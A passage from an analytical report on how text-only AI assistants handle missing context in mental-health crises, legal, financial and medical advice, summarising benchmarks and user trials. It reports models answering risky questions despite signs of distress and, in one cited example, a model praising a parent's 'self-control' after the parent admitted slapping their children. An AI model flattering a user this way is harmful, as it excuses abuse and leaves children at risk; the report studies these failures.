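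Other studies are less clear. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, people disclosed less to a live interviewer on video than in a web survey, but only by one of two measures. By the same measure, they disclosed more to a prerecorded interviewer than to a live one, so a live listener may inhibit disclosure more than a face does. *How does qualitative data collection modality affect disclosure of sensitive information* compared in-person and online interviews about pregnancy. Nobody interviewed in person mentioned taking medication for a mental health condition, while at least one person did in every other format. But admissions of drinking in pregnancy were slightly more common in person and in live text chat than in the other formats. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found no significant difference in how much people said they had disclosed, though with about 150 participants it could have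 missed a modest one.

Text probably helps some people to talk, though it is hard to say how many. It can also discourage people from talking, since Pew found that some chatbot users were uneasy about sharing health details.

### How crisis services work by text

Human counsellors already support people in crisis by text, without seeing or hearing them. The Dutch helpline 113 held more than 57,000 conversations by chat in 2018 and more than 35,000 by phone. According to *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, chat helplines do about as much good as telephone ones, and people choose them for privacy and the slower pace. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* cites a large study of a national helpline in which almost 70% of users found the chat helpful and 45% felt less suicidal afterwards. These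 figures come from users' own reports and don't show what would have happened without the chat.

Counsellors make up for the missing cues mainly by asking. Guidelines call for at least three questions about suicide risk, but *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that counsellors often leave them out. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, which covers a messenger service for young people, argues that chat needs its own standards for assessing risk because counsellors can't see the person's face or hear their voice. A list of compulsory questions can easily sound robotic, though. Suicidal young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* liked texting but disliked generic, robotic answers.

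As a last resort, the services typically contact emergency services if someone is in imminent danger and won't agree to a less intrusive safety plan, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. A chat assistant can ask the same questions and help write the same plan, but it generally can't send anyone to help in person.

Another difference matters more for detection. Someone who opens a suicide helpline's chat window has already indicated roughly why they are there, but opening a general-purpose assistant gives no such indication, because people also use it for everyday questions such as what to cook.

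### Whether chatbots connect the signs

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would notice distress expressed alongside an apparently factual question. The question would be harmless from most people, but not from someone who had just given a reason to worry. One model offered sympathy, recommended a mental health professional, and then answered the question anyway. Across this and other symptoms, the models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, while 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Companies have since replaced those models, but this failure is still worth testing for, because a reply can express concern well and still provide the information.

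Peart and colleagues made the test harder by separating the signs. They scripted a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as answering a friend's message or cooking with an almost empty cupboard. In the depression version, the user also mentions in passing that they are sleeping badly, eating little, avoiding people, struggling to concentrate and lacking motivation. Each model received these five remarks either all in the last message or one at a time across the conversation. Other versions dealt with psychosis and domestic abuse. Two mental health support workers decided how strong a response each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

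The counsellors' judgments hardly changed when the remarks were spread out, but the models met their standard less often. GPT-5.5 met it in 59% of conversations when the remarks came together and in 3% when they were scattered. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell similarly, to between 3% and 6%. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%.

A model with a low figure may still have detected the distress. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the scattered conversations, though less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57%. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products, so the products may do better. The script was also unfair to a model that asked how the user was, because the user's next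 message carried on with the task.

An obvious remedy is to gather the user's remarks before replying. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao. They wrote eight five-message conversations in which suicide risk gradually increased. In ordinary conversation, the assistants urged suitable real-world help in time in 12 of 24 cases. They did so in 21 of 24 when the researchers put all the user's messages so far into a fresh prompt and told the assistant to consider them together. Doubao improved the most, while ChatGPT did not improve.

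The remedy may also increase false alarms. In four further conversations that described severe distress with no sign of suicidal intent, the assistants wrongly identified suicide risk in 13 of 60 replies with the gathered messages, against 11 of 60 in ordinary conversation and 7 of 60 when they were given only the latest message. With so few conversations, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is as expected. Peart and colleagues did not test mild remarks that, taken together, give no reason for concern, so their results can't show which models would start responding with undue concern to one late night.

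Over a long conversation, clinicians detect suicidal thoughts more consistently than language models do, but not necessarily better. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts into therapy transcripts and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to tell them apart. Only the models got worse as the transcript before the statement grew longer, yet after 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians. The clinicians had only the transcript, as a text-only assistant does. If the best models can match them at reading it, much of a counsellor's advantage must lie in what the transcript leaves out and in what a counsellor can do next.

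Models that recognise a crisis often give incomplete guidance on what to do next. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians had written or revised. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. In a sample of those conversations, the model still offered some route to a human in 94.5% of cases, so the usual fault was vague or incomplete guidance. Scores were about the same whether the user was planning self-harm or already acting on the plan, although a counsellor would treat the second as far more urgent.

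A model can also stop treating harm as serious when the user plays it down. In an example from *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), a parent admits slapping their children, and the model replies that this is physical abuse and never okay. The parent then says they usually keep it under control, and the model's next reply praises their courage and self-control. A counsellor would still have to decide whether to report the case, and would want to know how the children were.

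### Which cues a user can type

Users can describe several of the cues in the table, but usually do so only if the assistant asks. They can say how they have slept, whether they can sit still, whether they have eaten or washed, and whether they have been drinking. These are undisclosed facts, and most people can also describe severe anxiety, the most common warning sign in the charts Busch and colleagues read. Spelling mistakes are a poor substitute for asking about alcohol, since people also type badly when they are tired, in a hurry or writing in a second language.

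Counsellors notice how a client changes over time, and an assistant can do something similar when it can see earlier messages. If a user who wrote long, chatty paragraphs last week now answers in three words, the assistant can mention the change and ask why. Without that history, it can still ask whether things have got worse.

The assistant can notice only some mismatches. It can't compare someone's words with their face, but it can compare them with their other words, for example when someone denies being suicidal in a message that reads like a goodbye. Liu and colleagues included conversations like this among their indirect ones, and the assistants responded less urgently to the indirect conversations than to the plain ones. Most counsellors would be more worried if they noticed such a contradiction in person.

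Text has no real equivalent for tone of voice or pauses. A four-minute gap before "no" could mean that the user was crying or had stepped away to make tea, and many assistants have no record of the gap. Asking users to describe their tone wouldn't help much, because tone is valuable when it contradicts what they choose to say.

A counsellor can ask a partner to leave the room and see them go. A text-only assistant can ask if the user is free to talk, but it cannot confirm that the conversation is private. A controlling partner may be reading over the user's shoulder, may check the phone later, or may even be the one typing the answers. These risks also apply to a checklist for domestic abuse, even though its yes-or-no questions are easy to ask by text.

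## What lawyers, financial advisers and their institutions verify

A British financial adviser's firm must learn about a client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives before recommending an investment, under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules (*COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*). If it can't, it must not recommend anything, although it can still carry out the client's own instructions. A text-only assistant can answer "should I put my savings in this fund?" even though it usually knows none of these things about the person asking.

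### What a financial adviser has to ask

Under the British rules, a client's finances include their regular income, assets, regular commitments and ability to bear losses. Their objectives include what the money is for, how long they want to invest it and how much risk they are willing to take. Their knowledge and experience cover the products they know, how often and how much they have traded, and their education and job.

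Willingness to take risk is easy to confuse with ability to bear losses. Bailey (2020) explains in *How to assess the client's knowledge and experience?* that willingness is how much volatility a client will accept, while ability depends on how far they rely on the money. Two people might both say they could live with a 30% fall, but one is 35 with a steady salary and the other needs the money next spring to pay for a care home. A fund that suits the 35-year-old could be ruinous for the other.

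*Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, part of the EU's main investment directive, contains the same duty in almost the same words. In the US, eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires brokers to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. They must judge this from the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Unlike the British rule, it doesn't expressly forbid a recommendation when some of this information is missing, but a broker who knew only the customer's risk tolerance would struggle to show a reasonable basis for a recommendation.

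British advisers must ask questions the client is likely to understand and consider whether any answers are obviously wrong. They can then rely on the answers without investigating each one, unless they know or ought to know that something is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. So most of the duty is asking questions and comparing the answers, which a text-only assistant can also do.

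Telling someone to keep an investment also counts as advice, so it isn't a safe default. When one person acts for another, the firm must consider the finances and objectives of the person who owns the money, but the knowledge of the person acting for them. A daughter who manages her father's savings may type a question as though the money were hers, and the assistant would then plan for her retirement instead of his.

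### What a lawyer has to establish

A lawyer first asks who the client is and who is on the other side, partly to check that the firm doesn't already act for the opponent. A text-only assistant may be advising both spouses in a divorce in separate chats without knowing it. That is less dangerous than it would be for a law firm, provided the product keeps the chats apart, but identity can still matter. When someone asks how to get a restraining order lifted, the assistant can't check whether the user is the person the order protects or the person it restrains.

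The lawyer also asks where and when things happened, because a good claim fails if it is filed after the deadline. In the US, for example, a worker generally has 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the federal agency, or 300 days if a state or local agency enforces a similar law. So an accurate answer about discrimination could be useless to someone sacked seven months ago, depending on where they worked. The user can type both facts in a few seconds if the assistant asks.

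Mental capacity is harder to establish by text. Under English law, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh up the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to choose a phone contract but not a pension. A lawyer in doubt can ask the client to explain the deal in their own words. An assistant can ask for the same explanation, but it can't tell whether the user wrote the reply, copied it or had help.

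Lawyers also have to think about pressure from relatives. The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) is the leading English judgment on wives who put up the family home as security for a husband's business debts. The Court of Appeal had required the wife's solicitor to be satisfied that the husband had not pressured or misled her. According to the Law Gazette's *Lords reduce the duty to wives*, this meant looking into the state of the business and the marriage. The Lords required the solicitor only to make sure that the wife understood what she was agreeing to.

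The Law Society of Scotland's *Risks in advising spouses* describes what a solicitor should do when advising a borrower's spouse. The solicitor should discuss the size of the debts, check whether other assets could pay them off, explain that the client has a choice, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or have the solicitor negotiate. This conversation should be in plain language, face to face, and without the borrower present. A text-only assistant can't confirm that the user is alone, so a typed "yes, I understand and I'm happy to sign" is much weaker evidence than the same words at the meeting.

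### Whether to sign and whether to transfer

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in England types: "My employer has offered me £40,000 to leave and wants my signature by Friday. My brother-in-law says I should also move my work pension into something I can get at now. Should I?" The table lists facts that could reverse the advice on either decision.

| Fact | How the advice could change | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
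| The offer came a week after she reported a safety problem | From signing to holding out for more | Undisclosed |
| She has a new job that starts next month | From holding out to signing | Undisclosed |
| The agreement makes her repay the money if she joins a competitor | From signing to asking for a change | Checkable, in the agreement |
| The time limit for a legal claim runs out next week | From negotiating to filing a claim first | Checkable, from the dates on her letters |
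| Similar employees have settled for twice as much | From signing to holding out | Institutional |
| Her pension promises an income for life | From moving it to keeping it | Checkable, on her pension statement |
| She has no other savings | From moving it to keeping it | Undisclosed |
| A doctor has told her she has only a few years to live | From keeping it to moving it | Undisclosed |
| The scheme's current offer for her pension is very low | From moving it to keeping it | Institutional |
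| The firm her brother-in-law recommends is not on the regulator's register | From moving it to keeping it | Checkable, online |
| Her brother-in-law is pressing her and can read the chat | From moving it to seeing an adviser alone | Examination-only in practice |
| She can't follow what she would be giving up | From either choice to an assessment of her capacity | Examination-only |

Her health could matter a lot to this decision. Suppose the pension would pay £12,000 a year from age 65, and the scheme offers £240,000 if she gives it up. Ignoring growth, inflation, tax and any pension for a surviving partner, she would have to live to 85 to receive £240,000 from the pension. She would receive £360,000 if she lived to 95 but only £60,000 if she died at 70, in which case moving the money could leave her family much better off. If she has a serious illness that nobody has diagnosed, that fact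 is examination-only.

She could supply eight of the twelve facts herself, so the assistant can ask her for them, but it still can't finish either job. In Britain, an agreement like this generally doesn't stop an employee from bringing employment claims unless an independent adviser has advised them on it. Someone with a promised-income pension worth more than £30,000 must take advice from an authorised adviser before transferring it. The assistant can help her prepare the right papers and questions for those meetings. It can also tell her that Friday's deadline doesn't apply to the pension transfer, so she shouldn't rush into it.

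### What an institution adds

An adviser's firm, surgery or clinic provides several things that an individual adviser could not.

An institution has earlier records. A chat product can partly match this by storing past conversations and letting users connect their files. But stored chats contain only what the user typed, with any mistakes and omissions, whereas other people wrote much of what is in a medical or pension record. Stored facts also go out of date. A British investment firm that advises a client over time must have procedures for keeping its information current. Similarly, an assistant that has stored that a user is married should check that this is still true before relying on it.

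A professional can also consult a colleague. A chat product can have a second model check the first one's answer, which may catch an error of law or arithmetic. But the second model receives the same text, so it is no more likely to detect that the brother-in-law is in the room. A human reviewer, such as a clinician who checks an assistant's answers, has the same problem unless they can contact the user.

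An assistant can match some of what local advisers know about services in their area. With web search, it can find a law centre's address and opening hours. But staff at a nearby advice bureau may know that the centre stopped taking housing cases last month, or which clinic will see someone today. A product could get closer to this if local organisations supplied it with current information.

A chat product can't give itself authority to act. An AI agent may be able to fill in and send a form, but an authorised adviser's signature counts because the adviser is licensed and answerable for the advice. A licensed firm that uses an assistant can take on that responsibility. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) notes that India's securities regulator makes firms responsible for the output of their AI tools. When someone uses a general-purpose assistant at home,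 usually no licensed firm is responsible for the answer.

Many professionals have a duty to report some dangers, such as suspected child abuse. A company can set up a team to review worrying chats and contact the authorities, but the team often won't know who or where the user is. The team could copy the professionals' reporting procedure, but matching their judgement would be harder with only typed words to go on, and a mistaken report can do a family real harm.

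Finally, a later appointment lets a professional catch an error. A surgery can also ring the family, and a law firm's diary will flag a deadline even if the client has forgotten it. A chat product can send a message the next day asking how a sick child is, but if nobody replies, the child may be well or in hospital, or the parent may have ignored the notification. Assistants could at least copy the out-of-hours services that see any child whose parent rings back, by treating a second message about the same worry as a reason to defer to a professional.

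### Tests with missing legal facts

People without legal training leave out facts that decide cases. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students had two minutes to read about a real Chinese civil case, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the other students included 68.1% in messages that were almost as long. Real litigants might leave out more or less than these students did, because they know far more about their own case but are less neutral.

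When the researchers gave three models messages with essential details missing, only 4.2–7.3% of the replies pointed out the omission, and 34.4–41.3% predicted the verdict anyway.

Models predicted court decisions better when told to ask questions, but still not as well as when they had all the facts. The researchers prepared a complete and an incomplete consultation for each of 432 cases, and a simulated client answered the models' questions. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the court and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, scored 0.431 on the incomplete consultations, 0.518 after up to three rounds of questions, and 0.646 on the complete ones. Asking questions therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the incomplete and complete consultations. In a separate test using conversations in which its questions missed the decisive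 facts, it scored 0.386, lower than when it asked nothing. Perhaps the extra conversation made an incomplete case look complete.

The client's account can also be wrong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 Chinese and US court cases into simulated consultations that kept what the client believed separate from what the court found. About two-thirds of the facts were in dispute. The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning after interviewing the client. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with argumentative clients.

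In one case, a client gave evasive answers about whether a published photo identified a child and where an online report had come from. Kimi K2.6 assumed that the photo did identify the child and that the report was fabricated. In another, the conversation supported every claim in a memo by Claude Opus 4.6, but the model had accepted the client's theory that the employer underpaid wages without first testing whether a contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. Newer models may do better, but checking a memo against the conversation still wouldn't reveal that kind of error.

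Whether a question is good depends on the case. *PLawBench* (2026) takes points off models that dwell on possible retaliation or the client's feelings and so delay questions about contracts and payments. That makes sense in a dispute over a debt, but the right advice for the woman whose brother-in-law wants her to move her pension may depend on whether she is under pressure.

### Tests with missing financial facts

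A financial answer can be wrong for the user even when every number in it is right. Yadav and colleagues give the example of an Indian fund sold in two versions with different fees, which returned 14.72% and 13.97% a year over the same three years. A user who holds one version and asks for "the fund's return" could be given the figure for the other.

In one experiment, an investor living abroad wanted to know how much would reach their bank account if they sold an investment. The correct answer was 536,350 rupees, because India withholds tax from non-residents, while a resident would have received 552,835. When the researchers removed residency from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. They had chosen this model because it had failed in earlier runs, so the result shows how the error happens but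 not how often.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better. When they could look up the investor's details, they did so without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs. A text-only assistant has no profile to check, so it would have to ask for those details, and these runs don't show whether the models would have asked.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from exam-style finance questions and reported in *RealFin* that general-purpose models tended to guess. But several models scored higher on the incomplete questions than on the complete ones, so I would not put much weight on this result.

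Models can also make little use of the facts they are given. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and worked out which details best predicted the recommended portfolios. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income made little difference. For GPT-5.4, the weight was more evenly distributed.

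A single answer about risk is a lot to base financial advice on, especially as people often change it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey in which 41% of households answered the risk question differently in 2009 than in 2007. Some probably had good reason to, since the financial crisis happened in between. When the researchers changed only this answer in 800 household profiles, seven models changed the share of stocks they recommended by 10 to 16 percentage points on average.

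Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some of their recommendations vary less, but it also raised the recommended share for people who wanted no risk from 4% to 22%. Asking the client a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test where the client corrected a mistaken answer after one such question, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. Real clients may not correct themselves so readily, but asking takes only one message.

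### Errors when the question seems complete

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, and another model marked the responses. The average score was 82%, but 14% of responses scored below 65%. The researchers round this to one in ten, though it is closer to one in seven, and describe these responses as potentially problematic or even harmful. Some may only have left out useful points.

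The questions in HelpBench give enough context for a reply in one turn, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models handle missing facts. Many real questions give less context, and models could easily do worse on them. Even with enough context, most models answered a question about removing spyware with technical instructions and did not mention that suddenly removing it can provoke an abuser to violence. Before anyone touched the phone, a domestic abuse adviser would want to know whether the abuser was likely to notice and whether the user had somewhere safe to go.

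## What users leave out and how that changes the advice

In a randomised trial in 2024, two people played the same patient, who had bleeding around the brain, using a description that included the word "suddenly". Both told GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, about a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The model correctly recommended emergency care to that person and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

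Suggesting a dark room was poor advice even without that word, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis. But the user could have typed the missing word in a second, and the conversation that included it ended well.

### Where the right answer got lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers gave each participant up to two scenarios and asked what care they needed and which conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health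 websites.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model. So on average, about 26 points of the 60-point drop happened because no relevant condition came up. The other 34 or more points were lost when the chatbot suggested a relevant condition but the participant didn't include one in their final answer.

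Incomplete messages explain part of the 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, sometimes because the chatbot asked. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant whose scenario was gallstones. They didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

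The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the participants, because the researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions. A participant who asks "Could this be related to stress?" may get an answer only about stress. Nobody knows how many of the 26 points are due to omitted facts.

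The advice was rarely clear enough to blame the remaining 34 points on people ignoring it. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking from the chatbots' suggestions. Someone without medical training who reads two or three possible causes has little basis for choosing between them. The assistant might solve this by saying clearly which possibility matters most and what to do about it, but not by asking better questions.

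Missing facts also made less difference to the choice of care than to the diagnosis. Given the full scenario, the models recommended the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, while people using them chose it in less than 44.2%. If every participant had disclosed everything and followed the model's recommendation, the share of correct choices would have risen by about 12 percentage points.

The participants weren't ill, and it's hard to say which way that biases the results. They had all the relevant facts in writing, mixed with irrelevant ones, whereas a real patient has to notice the relevant facts first. But a real patient can feel where it hurts and has much more reason to be careful than a participant who was paid £2.25.

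Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. It also did well on different scenarios than people did. The legal tests with simulated clients may therefore overstate how well asking questions works with real clients.

### Why people leave things out

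People often don't know which symptoms matter. One participant in the Oxford trial seems to have held information back on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Withholding information this way makes a medical assistant less accurate.

People may also put less effort into what they write to a machine. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues in which 500 people wrote reports about an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The reports averaged 255.6 characters when people thought a doctor would read them and 228.7 when they thought a chatbot would. The researchers also scored the reports with a language-model measure that physicians had validated, and found those written for the chatbot less useful for judging urgency, even among people who had the symptoms at the time.

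The difference in length is only about five words, and an average can't show which words went missing. Still, "suddenly" is one word.

The researchers suspect that many people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern, so they leave out whatever makes their case unusual. Distrust and worries about privacy could have the same effect. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which people opened up more to a virtual human they believed was automated, because someone can be franker with a machine about things they find shameful and still describe a headache less thoroughly.

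### Trials with newer models

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) called the Oxford trial the largest user study of its kind when the results came out in February 2026. The models tested were already old by then, because the researchers had collected the data between August and October 2024.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, report a much larger study, in which 13,917 Fitbit app users described their real symptoms to a research chatbot. The chatbot was built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a somewhat newer model that is also several generations old now. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, meaning their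 list of five possible diagnoses more often included the one a clinician had given the user.

This is good evidence that missing facts lower accuracy, since only the model's instructions differed between versions. But it depends on the small minority of users who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses were probably wrong or out of date.

The four versions that asked questions listed the right diagnosis roughly three-quarters of the time. The most comparable Oxford figure is the 66–73% of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, rather than the 34.5% of participants who named one at the end. Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot suggested but not what the user then decided, so the study can't show whether people still miss the right diagnosis after the chatbot suggests it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit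 preparation* (2026) doesn't settle this either, because it compared chatbots that help people prepare for an appointment they already have.

### The same answer for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rating advice on health and money. A *context-blind rating*, the kind most safety tests use, judges the advice without knowledge of the person who received it, while a *context-aware rating* takes that knowledge into account.

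The researchers first needed client profiles, so they used an online research platform to recruit professionals with a postgraduate degree and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice. The professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each of eight themes, such as debt or weight management. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse. The professionals described each client and the risks that bad advice would pose, then filled in 14 details, including age, income, savings, family and health. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level for each theme, 72 in all.

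GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 48 questions that resembled Reddit posts but contained no personal details. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a user profile and once with one. The table gives the average ratings.

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
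|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

For highly vulnerable users, the safety rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability it rose slightly, presumably because mediocre advice is less likely to harm someone with savings and good health.

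One of the highly vulnerable users is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The advice was to weigh yourself once or twice a week, measure your waist and eat a bit less. The suggestion that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional came only at the end, after the instructions that could trigger a relapse.

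The other example that Kempermann and colleagues describe in detail is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the advice is to keep it in a savings account while he thinks. His debt costs over 20% a year and savings earn about 4%, so delaying repayment of the whole debt would cost him about $47 a month. But the next step in the answer is to pay off high-interest debt. The answer could have been simpler, and its talk of Treasury bills might put him off, but it is far less dangerous than the advice to the girl.

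Professionals designed these clients to be people whom bad advice could harm. The drop from 5 to 3 therefore shows how poorly an ordinary answer can suit such people, but it doesn't measure how often they ask for advice.

### Adding facts to the question

Real users usually say something about themselves, so in a second experiment Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. They chose the details first by what professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and then by what regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, and for health questions they shared 4.5 of their top five details on average. Users may mention less in practice than they said they would, since people in the Oxford trial left out facts that were on the page in front of them.

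Adding five details raised the context-aware rating for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, but did not close the gap between the two ratings. For health advice, the average gap fell from 2.22 to 1.44 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.14 to 1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For financial advice, it fell from 1.74–1.88 points to 0.71–0.89, depending on the model.

These differences are absolute values, so they wouldn't reach zero even if knowing the user made the advice look safer as often as more dangerous. With five details, users of low vulnerability still had a difference of 0.71 to 0.81 points for financial advice. The difference was hardly larger for highly vulnerable users, which suggests that five details provided most of the benefit of a full profile for questions about money. They helped much less with health questions.

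An assistant sometimes has the decisive fact but doesn't change its advice enough. For questions about weight, the professionals ranked health first, so even the version with a single detail would have mentioned the girl's anorexia. At other times the assistant lacks the decisive fact. For questions about drinking and other risky habits, the professionals ranked health only fifth and hardly agreed on the order.

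### Facts the user had already typed

A user may also have mentioned the decisive fact in a conversation last month. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories, from December 2022 to February 2026, of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on Kempermann and colleagues' scale, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower.

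About one in five of the health conversations was high-risk on the context-blind rating. The share was 40–48% for questions about managing a condition and 8–12% for general health information.

For the context-aware rating, another model searched each user's earlier conversations for lasting facts about their health, habits, family and finances. It found relevant facts for 427 users, who accounted for 5,657 of the health conversations. When the rating included these facts, the share of those conversations rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, with an increase of 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of those first rated high-risk became low-risk. These users' conversations were riskier than average to begin with, so the 44.9% doesn't apply to all 15,555 conversations.

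For example, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting exercises to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. Without the user's history, the advice scored 6, because the main danger was a strain from poor technique. But the user had mentioned surgery on the small intestine, after which such exercises can cause a hernia or internal tearing. With that history, the score fell to 1. ChatGPT also encouraged a user in Brazil to get closer to a relative who, according to an earlier conversation, had abused them as a child.

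Of the main topics, fitness had the largest increase in every country, at 26 to 30 points. Most people can safely follow ordinary fitness advice, and someone who asks about muscle tone may not see it as a medical question, so they have little reason to mention an old operation.

In all these cases the user had already told ChatGPT the fact that changed the rating. The method guarantees this, because the profiles contained only what users had told ChatGPT. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that in the high-risk conversations they examined, the information needed to avoid harm was usually in the user's history. ChatGPT often adapted its tone and content to what it knew without adding a warning or a referral. Sometimes this information was in the conversation itself. One user had a haemoglobin level of 6.6, which is severe anaemia, and ChatGPT advised diet and exercise.

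A fact in the user's history was not necessarily available to ChatGPT. At launch, ChatGPT carried nothing over from one conversation to the next, and the researchers treat the history as information the model could plausibly have had. Someone who described their operation in March could easily assume in June that the assistant remembers it, and so not mention it again. If the assistant can't see the March conversation, it has to ask, even though the company may still have the answer on its servers.

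Newer versions of ChatGPT weren't reliably safer. The context-blind high-risk share rose in all four countries between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, including from 10.9% to 28.9% in India. With GPT-5.2 it fell to 13.8% in India and also fell in Nigeria, though the numbers for that model are small. Part of the rise may be an artefact of conversation length, because one bad reply makes a whole conversation high-risk. If newer models hold longer conversations, the share could rise even if each reply is as safe as before.

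### How far to trust the ratings

Both rating studies use a model as the judge, and neither had clinicians or financial advisers check the model's scores. A researcher in the ChatGPT study read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. But the researcher was looking for faults in conversations the model had already flagged, and didn't check for dangerous replies it had missed.

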